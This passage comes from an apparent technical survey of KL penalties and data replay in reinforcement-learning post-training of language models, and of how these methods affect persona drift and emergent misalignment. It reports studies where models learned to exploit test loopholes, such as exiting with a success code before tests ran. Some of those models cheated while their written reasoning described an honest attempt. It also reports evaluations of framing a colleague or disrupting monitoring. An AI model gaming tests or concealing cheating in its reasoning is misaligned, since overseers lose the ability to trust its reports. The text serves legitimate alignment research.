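The reward for a correct answer is 1. With the trained assistant as the reference and β = 0.1, the penalty for changing completely from the helper to the contemptuous character exceeds the gain in reward, even if accuracy rises from zero to 100%. At β = 0.001, an accuracy improvement of 1.4 percentage points is enough to offset the penalty. The reference determines which character the penalty favors, but a tiny β can make its effect almost irrelevant.

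So for a team that starts RL from a finished assistant, removing the KL penalty means losing much protection only if the team would otherwise have used a fairly large β and summed the penalty over each response.

### Prompts outside the training set

Even with a large β and a well-behaved reference, the penalty gives limited protection because it is computed only on the RL prompts. If 1% of them are chat prompts and the rest are mathematics problems, a change of 5 nats on the chat prompts adds 0.05 to the average KL, or 0.00005 to the penalty at β = 0.001. If none are chat prompts, a change in the model's chat behavior adds nothing to the penalty.

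The penalty may still affect chat indirectly. The model uses the same parameters for everything, so penalizing changes to its mathematics responses may undo a change that would also have appeared elsewhere. But many parameter settings produce nearly the same mathematics responses, and their chat responses may differ.

Mathematics and coding prompts may also be poor places to look for changes in a persona. In the research that Anthropic describes, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in simulated conversations about coding, but drifted steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed them about their own nature. This suggests that an assistant's character is least stable on the kinds of prompts that reasoning datasets leave out, although the drift happened within a conversation, with the parameters fixed, and so doesn't measure the effect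 of RL.

Oh and colleagues found that RL on verifiable problems made their models less sensitive to the persona assigned in a prompt. This is useful when a user wants the same right answer whatever persona the model is playing, but a drawback when the user wants the model to play the character. The reward depended only on the outcome of the task, so training did not directly target either effect.

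### Wording, values and inherited flaws

KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so it measures changes of wording and changes of values in the same way. Suppose the reference model opens its replies with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Certainly" the other 90%. If the policy always writes "Sure", that trivial change produces a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Suppose the reference model also answers "Yes" 10% of the time when a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed heart medicine. A policy that always answers "Yes" could kill someone, but its KL divergence on that answer is the same 2.3 nats.

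A change of style can easily add more KL than the dangerous medical advice. A slightly plainer style that differs by 0.01 nats per token adds 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a penalty that sums over tokens would resist it more than four times as strongly. A developer could give the important prompts more weight, but would first have to identify them, which the KL formula doesn't help with.

The penalty also preserves faults. Suppose the reference assistant flatters users in 30% of its replies and the developer adds a reward of 0.1 for replies without flattery. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still flatters users in 14% of its replies. At β = 0.001, the flattery practically disappears, but so would any good habit that lowered the reward by 0.1. The same β applies to both, so developers can't use it to preserve only the good habits. It is better to correct known faults before freezing the reference.

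Rare faults also survive, because the tilt multiplies probabilities by positive numbers and so never reduces one to zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model contains an ill-behaved component that differs enough from the rest, some prompt can bring it out, however small its weight. Each sentence in the prompt that sounds like the bad component raises its weight. If each such sentence adds 1 nat of evidence on average, a component that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about 14 sentences. A policy that stays very close to its reference will respond to such a prompt much as the reference does.

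This theorem assumes that the mixture accurately describes the model's responses to long and unusual prompts, and it does not show that such prompts are easy to find. It matters for the penalty because the rare persona can remain even when training statistics look excellent on ordinary prompts.

### When the reference is an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a policy can stay close to a model that imitates people without staying close to the people. Suppose a human tutor never insults students, a model that imitates the tutor insults them once in 1,000 replies, and a policy copies the model exactly. The policy's KL from the model is zero, and the tutor's KL from the model is only 0.001 nats. But the policy's KL from the tutor is infinite, because the policy sometimes insults students and the tutor never does.

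Pretraining tends to leave this sort of surplus. The loss is high when a model gives a low probability to something people wrote, but it penalizes outputs that no person would produce only because they take probability from the ones people do produce. A careful imitator also can't rule out many behaviors in an unfamiliar situation, since it has never seen what the person would do there.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator, which mixes every computable way of predicting the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that imitates people well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until a specified event occurs, then acts to get the highest possible reward. If the event has never occurred, both programs fit the data equally well. When the addition takes Δ bits, the altered programs together have at least 2^−Δ of the weight. By the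 mixture bound, a policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator. An addition of 20 bits would give a weight of about one in a million and a limit of 13.9 nats.

More training data tightens this limit only indirectly, by making the simplest new event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also trained an RL agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They first tried a constant penalty per token but could not find a good value. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible compared with the reward, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never began to learn. They instead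 gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After that, the base model also gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added little KL. Similarly, the opening sentence in the persona example accounted for most of the 4.6 nats. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original base model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

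Lengthening the conversation without raising the KL budget did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats, silence became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL rather than KL per token. This is a good reason not to treat a small per-token average as a sign that the persona is safe.

The experiment is small and uses a crude reward, and the idealized imitator in the theorem could never run on a real computer. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not confirm one step of the theory, that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. But the KL limit did not exclude silence from a teacher, even though the base model assigned it a low probability and real teachers would presumably be silent even less often.

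They would keep the KL limit but change the reference. They prove that limiting total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, would be worse, because the only actions that become more common under that limit are ones that maximize reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. Their proposed reference would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that is still plausible, and would use the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, staying within a given KL of this reference guarantees staying within the same KL of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model.

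### Whether strong RL still selects a persona

All of this assumes that the policy is a mixture of characters from the reference model. Researchers disagree about whether this is still a good description after a lot of RL.

Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, give two reasons to think that it does. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that a model already has. A base model can write good code, for example, but often writes bad code because bad code is common in its training text. They also cite research in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. Second, pretraining already builds flexible machinery for simulating people who pursue goals. Post-training would more likely adapt this machinery than build a new kind of agent beside it, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different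 animals.

They also point to an internal feature in GPT-4o, the one that most strongly controlled its emergent misalignment. This feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the bad behavior seems to have drawn on an existing type of character. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, as a base model might. An agent with strong goals of its own would have less reason to act like a text predictor whenever the chat format is missing.

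The opposing view is that RL can do more than select among characters learned in pretraining, because a program that checks answers reinforces any strategy that works, including one that no character in the pretraining text would have used. A little RL may look like selection because careful, helpful behavior earns reward and also resembles a familiar character. With more RL, the behavior that earns reward can stop resembling any familiar character. For example, if a model's written reasoning becomes hard for people to read, RL no longer looks like selection among human writers.

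Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, although they hope it won't. Training might start with a model that predicts a helpful agent, then remove everything except the part that plans and pursues goals. Or a full description of the right helpful character might be more complicated than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Training that favors simplicity would then favor that combination over the helpful character.

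Marks and colleagues also think the evidence does not fit the extreme version of their own view, in which fine-tuning is nothing but conditioning. They cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which RL builds a simple mechanism that switches between personas. A model trained to keep users engaged might try one persona after another until the user responds. Each reply would come from a recognizable persona, but none of those personas would itself be trying to keep the user engaged.

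The limit of −ln w applies only to behavior that is already in the mix, not to reasoning that no persona would write. If such reasoning differs from the reference by 0.5 nats per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 5,000 nats. Even at β = 0.001, the summed penalty is then 5, far more than the reward for a right answer, while the penalty averaged over tokens is only 0.0005. A summed penalty can therefore penalize strange text much more than a fluent but unpleasant character.

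A switching mechanism would be hard to detect by measuring KL, because each persona it used would stay within its own small limit. An agent that wrote exactly what the reference assistant would write on every training prompt would add no KL, even if it behaved differently on other prompts. Low KL is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute. To decide between them, researchers have to test how a model behaves on prompts unlike the ones it trained on.

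## Experiments on KL penalties, persona drift and misalignment

Several studies have trained models with and without a KL penalty and then tested their behavior on prompts unrelated to the training task. The penalty worked best in short supervised runs that started from a model already trained as an assistant. The evidence from RL is more limited and less favorable.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

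*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning an assistant on the same data. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the datasets covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Training used 25,000 to 800,000 tokens and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only small matrices added to the network. One method was plain SFT, and another added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and the original assistant as the reference.

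The persona test consisted of questions about the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The score is the probability that the model's answer matches the one a person with the trait would give. After SFT on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the score rose clearly at token budgets of 400,000 and above. With the KL penalty, it stayed statistically indistinguishable from the original model's score at every budget. Another method, ORPO, did equally well, but it also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, whereas the KL run used only the original model as a reference.

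The rise under SFT is surprising because the solutions contained nothing harmful. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed mostly stable under most methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the rise.

The runs were tiny for reasoning-model training. If R1's responses averaged 2,000 tokens, a single update in its training would have used more text than the largest run here. The penalized model also learned the task more slowly, which may explain some of its stability. The penalty did not improve every kind of safety. After KL-penalized training on mathematics, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded 11.5% of the time, averaged over all budgets. This was the highest rate of the six methods, compared with 8.5% after SFT. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that the penalty slowed the growth of this vulnerability at larger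 budgets, which the average could hide.

### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

A harder test is whether the penalty can prevent emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs, each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers containing either insecure code or bad legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, and a second model graded each answer for alignment and coherence.

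They compared the KL penalty with several other defenses. Feature-space regularization penalizes changes in the network's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training shifts the parameters less in that direction, and removes it afterward. Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, here 5% as many as the harmful ones. These are the averages over the four datasets.

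| Defense | Misaligned answers, other subjects | Incoherent answers, other subjects | Harmful answers, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-space regularization | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

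A high figure in the last column counts as success. The study is written from the perspective of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, and the harmful answers stand in for whatever unusual behavior a customer's data is meant to teach. The KL penalty removed 92% of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of the intended learning.

No value of β avoided this trade-off. At β = 0.01, the model learned the task fully, but 14.9% of its answers on other subjects were still misaligned. At β = 0.3, misalignment almost disappeared, but harmful answers in the trained subject also fell, to 4.5%. Similarly, in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, β = 0.1 reduced misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% but also reduced harmful answers in the trained subject from 44.4% to 18.7%.

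A β of 0.001 was enough for Vennemeyer and colleagues, but ten times that value left most of the misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. The training data may partly explain the difference, since harmful advice presumably pushes a model toward a bad character much harder than correct mathematics does. Kaczér and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high. A developer therefore can't assume that a β that was safe in one study will be safe on another dataset.

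How much the KL penalty reduced accuracy on harmless tasks depended on how strongly the task contradicted the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic in which the operators change meaning, so 4 + 2 might equal 8. SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of it, while the model trained with the KL penalty scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training. But on questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalized model slightly beat SFT, by 44.6% to 41.6%. This is probably because the reference model gives almost no probability to "4 + 2 = 8", while the Faroese answers are phrases taken from the passage.

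### Choosing examples instead of penalizing change

Interleaving preserved the intended task because it doesn't resist change on the training prompts. It only requires the model to keep answering ordinary requests in an ordinary way. Random examples often left the model incoherent, so Kaczér and colleagues selected them with a score,

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_aligned is the average loss per token that the original assistant has on an example, L_mis is the same average for several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps examples with unusually low loss from dominating. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High-scoring examples are ones that a good assistant would write and a bad one would not. Many of them were refusals, which also made the model less coherent, so the final version left refusals out.

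With the 32-billion-parameter model, adding selected examples at 5% left 4.5% of answers misaligned, more than the KL penalty did. Adding them at 50% reduced this to 0.3% with no loss on the intended task. Nearly all the figures from the harmful datasets come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

The KL penalty can also apply to prompts outside the task. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways to prevent emergent misalignment and similar failures when only a little alignment data is available. Adding that data to the training mix was not enough. A plain KL penalty computed on the alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, although every method traded some capability for alignment. Kaczér and colleagues reached a different conclusion about mixing in data, which may be because the two teams used different examples and different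 numbers of them.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner applied a KL penalty to prompts on other subjects and produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. This is good evidence that a penalty on the right prompts can separate a task from a persona. However, the published version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), found that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread, so a penalty in one stage may give no lasting protection if a later stage runs without it.

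### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

All of these results come from supervised training on text that the model did not write. Kaczér and colleagues also tried their defenses with GRPO, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school mathematics problems with a language model as the grader. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty (β = 0), to 88% with β = 0.1 and to 78% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61% with β = 1. Alternating RL batches with supervised ones did not hurt accuracy, while strong persona-vector steering lowered it to 38%. They did not measure misalignment in any of these models, so the experiment shows how each defense affects accuracy in RL but not whether it prevents misalignment there.

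In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model remained compatible with the assistant it had been before RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and used two tests. To measure handoff accuracy, they had the trained model and a frozen copy of the original take turns writing one step of the reasoning, and the program checked their joint answer. To measure legibility, they had the original predict each next token of the trained model's reasoning. The original's average surprise, in nats per token, is low when the reasoning resembles what it might have written.

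The paper's own method, tandem training, uses no KL penalty to keep the trained model compatible with the frozen original. During RL, the two models write each response together, switching at random points between words, and only the trained model's tokens contribute to the update. Reasoning that the original can't continue therefore earns less reward. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.

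| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with handoffs | Share kept | Surprise (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| GRPO, no penalty, stopped early | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

At β = 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1, the KL penalty made no visible difference. At β = 0.1, the model kept a larger share of its accuracy when it shared the work through handoffs, and the original model could predict its reasoning better. But its accuracy when working alone fell by 5.4 points, and its accuracy with handoffs was the lowest in the table. Keeping a larger share is also easier for a model that gained less from training.

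Stopping unpenalized training at step 120 instead of step 200 gave the same legibility as training with β = 0.1, and accuracy was about three points higher. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, but here the penalty looks slightly worse. The accuracies have standard errors of about two points, though, so the ranking of these two runs is uncertain.

Neither test measures persona directly. Both use only mathematics, and a model could become contemptuous in conversation while still writing algebra that the original model could continue. Legibility can also get worse for harmless reasons. GRPO without the penalty made the model overuse headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while tandem training made it favor phrases that connect one step to the next. These style changes would affect the probability the original model assigns to the text, but not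 how honest the assistant seems.

### Reinforcement learning with exploitable tests

The closest thing to a direct test is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) by Golechha, Black and Bloom. They used DAPO to train four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems, with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. The problems' tests had three loopholes, including one that let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The team then evaluated the models on unrelated prompts, including scenarios in which a model could frame a colleague or disrupt the system monitoring it.

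The models learned to cheat at most values of β, though they learned faster at lower values. The effect on misalignment was small and inconsistent. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average misalignment score was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In a wider search with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the score with one style of prompt was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. The penalty may have reduced misalignment there, but chance could account for much of the difference, since in a related experiment without a penalty, two runs of the smaller Olmo that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time.

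As a side effect of the penalty, models at β = 0.02 often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. In June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds and found the same pattern each time. The team favors the explanation that the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward what the reference model would have written, which is reasoning about how to solve the problem, while the reward for passing the tests keeps the models cheating. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and behavior.

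Low misalignment scores under a KL penalty are hard to interpret. Models that openly reasoned about cheating had misalignment rates about three times as high as those that hid it. When the team kept the penalty and added a reward for honest reasoning, the misalignment rate was high again, so the penalty alone was not preserving a good character. Models that cheat without reasoning about it may have just memorized the loopholes, or their misalignment may be harder to detect.

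Removing the penalty doesn't always lead to misalignment, either. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty on a much more varied set of exploitable tasks. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Yet tests of character, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users showed essentially no change. The same two models do become broadly misaligned after supervised training on harmful data, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a new disposition, but caution that the training may have been too weak to change their disposition. They did not train the models with the penalty for comparison.

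A strong penalty can also preserve cheating that training would otherwise have reduced. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), unpenalized RL reduced the share of accepted answers that were exploits, compared with the base model. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to the base model's level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The tilt formula predicts this return to the reference model's mix.

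### The missing experiment

The favorable results all come from supervised fine-tuning with an aligned reference. In the clearest of them, β was 0.1, a hundred times R1's coefficient of 0.001. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the first weights a penalty added to a supervised loss and the second weights a penalty set against normalized rewards. But when Jiao and colleagues tried both values in RL, 0.001 had no measurable effect and 0.1 reduced accuracy.

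No published study appears to have varied the KL coefficient β in a large RLVR run and measured the assistant's default persona. Golechha and colleagues came closest, but they deliberately trained models to cheat. Most reasoning recipes are designed to exclude loopholes, and drift could be smaller or of a different kind when models can't earn reward by cheating.

A study to fill this gap would train a finished assistant for thousands of steps on math and code problems whose answers can be checked reliably. It would compare β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 using a frozen reference model and at least three seeds for each value, or at least twelve runs in total. The penalty should go in the reward, because that gives the correct gradient for whole responses. Three more runs could replace the reference model every 400 steps, as DeepSeek did, and another three could compute the penalty on chat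 prompts, following Azarbal and colleagues.

The tests should use prompts unlike the training problems, such as requests for comfort, medical questions, pressure to agree with a false claim, offers of more power, and long conversations about the model's own nature. They should also include role-play, which RLVR can weaken. Each trait needs its own score, because an average would have hidden the change Kaplan found. To reliably detect a rise in a bad behavior from 2% of replies to 4%, a study needs about 1,100 replies from each of the two models, before allowing for differences between seeds. Recording the KL divergence on these prompts, in both directions, would show whether KL divergence, which developers already track, can be used to predict changes in these traits.

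Most importantly, the study must save checkpoints throughout training and compare models that solve the same share of problems. A penalized model usually learns less in the same number of steps, so it may keep its character only because it has changed less overall. If an unpenalized checkpoint with the same accuracy has the same persona scores, the penalty protects the persona no better than a shorter run would.

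## Replaying supervised and earlier data during RL

A KL penalty discourages change on the RL prompts, which can slow learning as well as drift. Replay instead adds examples of the behavior the developer wants to keep, so the model continues to train on that behavior while it learns something new. Because the developer chooses the examples, they can include requests for comfort or medical advice even if every RL problem is mathematical.

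### Training on chosen text

The combined loss is

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) − λ · E[ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where the average covers the replayed prompts x and responses y, and λ sets the weight of replay. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss, which falls as the replayed responses become more likely.

Minimizing this term is the same as minimizing KL(D ‖ π_θ), where D is the distribution of replayed responses. Chen and colleagues describe SFT this way, and RL as minimizing a KL divergence in the opposite direction. Because D comes first, the divergence is averaged over the text the developer supplied, whether or not the policy still produces it. Replay can therefore bring back a reply that the policy has stopped giving. A KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples can't easily do this, because the reply hardly ever appears in them.

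Replay also has a different target from a KL penalty. In the math problem with four possible responses, a KL penalty keeps the ratio of assistant voice to odd voice at 4:1 among right answers. If the developer replays only right answers in the assistant voice, and both voices earn the same reward, the best policy always uses the assistant voice.

Now suppose the replay set contains only the warm reply to the nervous speaker, but the blunt reply earns δ more reward. If p is the probability of the warm reply, the policy maximizes

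−δ · p + λ · ln p,

apart from a constant. The slope is zero at p = λ/δ, so the best policy gives the warm reply with that probability, or always if λ is at least δ. The table compares this with a textbook KL penalty toward a reference model that gives the warm reply 90% of the time.

| Extra reward for the blunt reply | Warm replies, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | Warm replies, replay with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
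| 1 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 100% |

The coefficients β and λ are not interchangeable, so the table doesn't show that replay is stronger in general. But replay can fully protect a habit against a small bias in the reward, which a KL penalty toward this reference cannot do at any β.

Replay is still supervised training, and text in a style unlike the model's own can itself cause drift. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on other models' answers caused heavy forgetting, while SFT on responses from a model already trained with RL caused no more forgetting than RL did. The safest text to replay is therefore probably close to what the model would write anyway.

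### InstructGPT's pretraining term

OpenAI added a replay term to RLHF in 2022, when it trained InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π_θ(z) ],

where π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning, z is text from the pretraining data, and γ is the weight of the replay term. They called this version PPO-ptx.

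Without the last term, the model did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". These losses occurred despite a KL penalty. Some may have happened during SFT, though, in which case a penalty toward the SFT model would have preserved them.

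Adding pretraining text greatly reduced the losses, and human raters liked the responses about as much as before. But on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, raters liked the larger PPO-ptx models slightly less. On TruthfulQA, the other RLHF models improved, but the smallest PPO-ptx model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. Part of the reason may be that web text repeats many popular misconceptions.

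### DeepSeek-R1's supervised round

*DeepSeek-R1* describes alternating supervised training with RL. The developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of "cold-start" examples of conversational reasoning, then ran RL on problems with checkable answers. They sampled solutions from the RL model and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. To these they added about 200,000 other examples, including writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, many of them from the supervised data for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. After fine-tuning on the combined set, they ran RL again with both checkable problems and learned rewards.

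The table shows the scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Supervised round | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
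| Final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning RL changed the two judged scores only slightly, and in opposite directions, so the supervised round had little lost performance to restore. The supervised round raised both scores a little, but the final RL stage raised them much more. This suggests that rewarding good replies directly did more than replaying examples of them. However, the comparison is biased toward the reward, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments made with ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek also did not report a run without the supervised round, so we can't tell how the final model would have scored without it.

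The final stage lasted 1,700 steps but used general prompts and learned preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on those rewards led the model to exploit them. Supervised examples have no score to exploit, which is one reason to keep replaying some of them even when a reward for good manner is available.

### Abilities gained and lost in the same run

InstructGPT's pretraining term was meant to protect abilities the model had before RL. A model can also lose abilities it gained during RL. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites work on mathematical reasoning in which models scored between 6.4% and 56.1% on a measure of this kind of forgetting.

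*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, a November 2026 paper from New York University and Microsoft Research, explains how this can happen even when the set of training problems never changes. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong responses, and the policy generates those responses. As the policy changes, different problems provide a training signal and RL reinforces different solutions. The policy may drift away from a solution that RL no longer reinforces. If it drifts so far that it never samples the solution, RL can't reinforce it again.

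The researchers measured gains and losses separately. Let m(q, t) be the accuracy on question q at checkpoint t, m*(q) the highest accuracy at any checkpoint so far, and T the final checkpoint. Then

attained gain = E[ m*(q) − m(q, 0) ]

unrecovered loss = E[ m*(q) − m(q, T) ],

where both averages cover all test questions. If accuracy on a question starts at 20%, peaks at 90% and ends at 60%, the attained gain is 70 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. The net improvement is the difference, 40 points, which is all that an ordinary accuracy score would show.

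The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which exaggerates both quantities. As a check, the researchers chose the best checkpoint using half of the responses and scored it on the other half. On the training problems, this stricter estimate still showed considerable forgetting in mathematics, but little in coding.

To test whether data order causes forgetting, they ran SFT on the original model using the successful responses from GRPO runs. One copy was trained on the responses in the order RL had produced them, and another on the same responses shuffled. In all six combinations of model and task, the ordered copy had a higher attained gain and a higher unrecovered loss. It finished with lower accuracy in four of the six. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the original order led to an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a final accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and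 57.0% after shuffling.

This is good evidence that order alone can cause forgetting, because the responses and training settings were identical. The result also held when the researchers kept responses from groups in which every answer was right, so forgetting doesn't happen only because RL stops training the model on problems it has mastered. Shuffling isn't possible during RL because it would require responses the policy hasn't generated yet, but a developer can store old successes and replay them.

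In the RL experiments, the replay term was the average log-probability per token of stored successes, with λ = 0.1. The chance of replaying a problem was proportional to

(1 − p) · c,

where p is the policy's success rate when it last attempted the problem. The factor c drops to zero after a replay and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the data. Replay therefore favors hard problems without repeating the same few. The main runs used no KL penalty. The table shows five of the eight combinations of model and task, with coverage defined as the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

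| Task and model | Accuracy, without / with replay | Unrecovered loss, without / with replay | Coverage before RL | Coverage after RL, without / with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 5.7 / 2.4 | 76.4 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 0.2 / 1.7 | 22.4 | 31.8 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 17.5 / 4.5 | 77.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 |
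| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 7.7 / 1.7 | 60.2 | 42.7 / 57.8 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 9.1 / 6.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 / 77.9 |

In mathematics, replay reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's attained gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but it reduced the unrecovered loss by twice as much. In both mathematics and coding, every model could solve fewer problems within 64 attempts after RL without replay than before training. Replay restored most of the lost coverage, but never all of it.

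In letter arithmetic, where each letter stands for a digit, ordinary RL had little unrecovered loss because it stopped learning within about 150 steps. The policy could no longer solve puzzles it had solved before, and the answers in each sampled group became all wrong, which left no training signal. Replay kept the old solutions available, and accuracy nearly doubled.

The fixed KL penalties described earlier, with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01, could preserve the original model's abilities, but they worked less well than replay. On mathematics, both left more unrecovered loss, and neither matched replay's final accuracy or coverage. A penalty toward the original model penalizes solutions discovered during RL as drift, and it discourages changes to wrong responses, which the developer has no reason to preserve.

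The difference was larger at high learning rates. Ordinary RL on mathematics collapsed at rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006, and the penalty did not reliably prevent this. Training with replay remained stable at both rates. At the higher rate, the model trained with replay learned more and lost less than the one trained with the penalty at the lower rate. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the tests measured problem solving.

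### Penalizing change on a separate set of inputs

Some methods combine features of replay and a KL penalty by comparing the policy with the frozen reference model on inputs outside the RL task. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these inputs can be meaningless.

They trained the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text. Each run covered one subject, such as navigation or questions about medical textbooks. Average scores on other tests stayed roughly level, but some individual scores fell sharply. After medical training, the smallest model's score for counting objects in images fell by 67%, while its scores on other tasks rose. This qualifies the earlier evidence that RL forgets little, although Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting in models that handle only text.

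Their method, Content-Free Anchoring, uses sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Before RL, the frozen reference model reads them once, and the software stores a summary of its next-token prediction at each position. During RL, the policy reads some of the same sequences and incurs the penalty

λ · w · ‖ E_π_θ[e_v] − E_π_ref[e_v] ‖² / d

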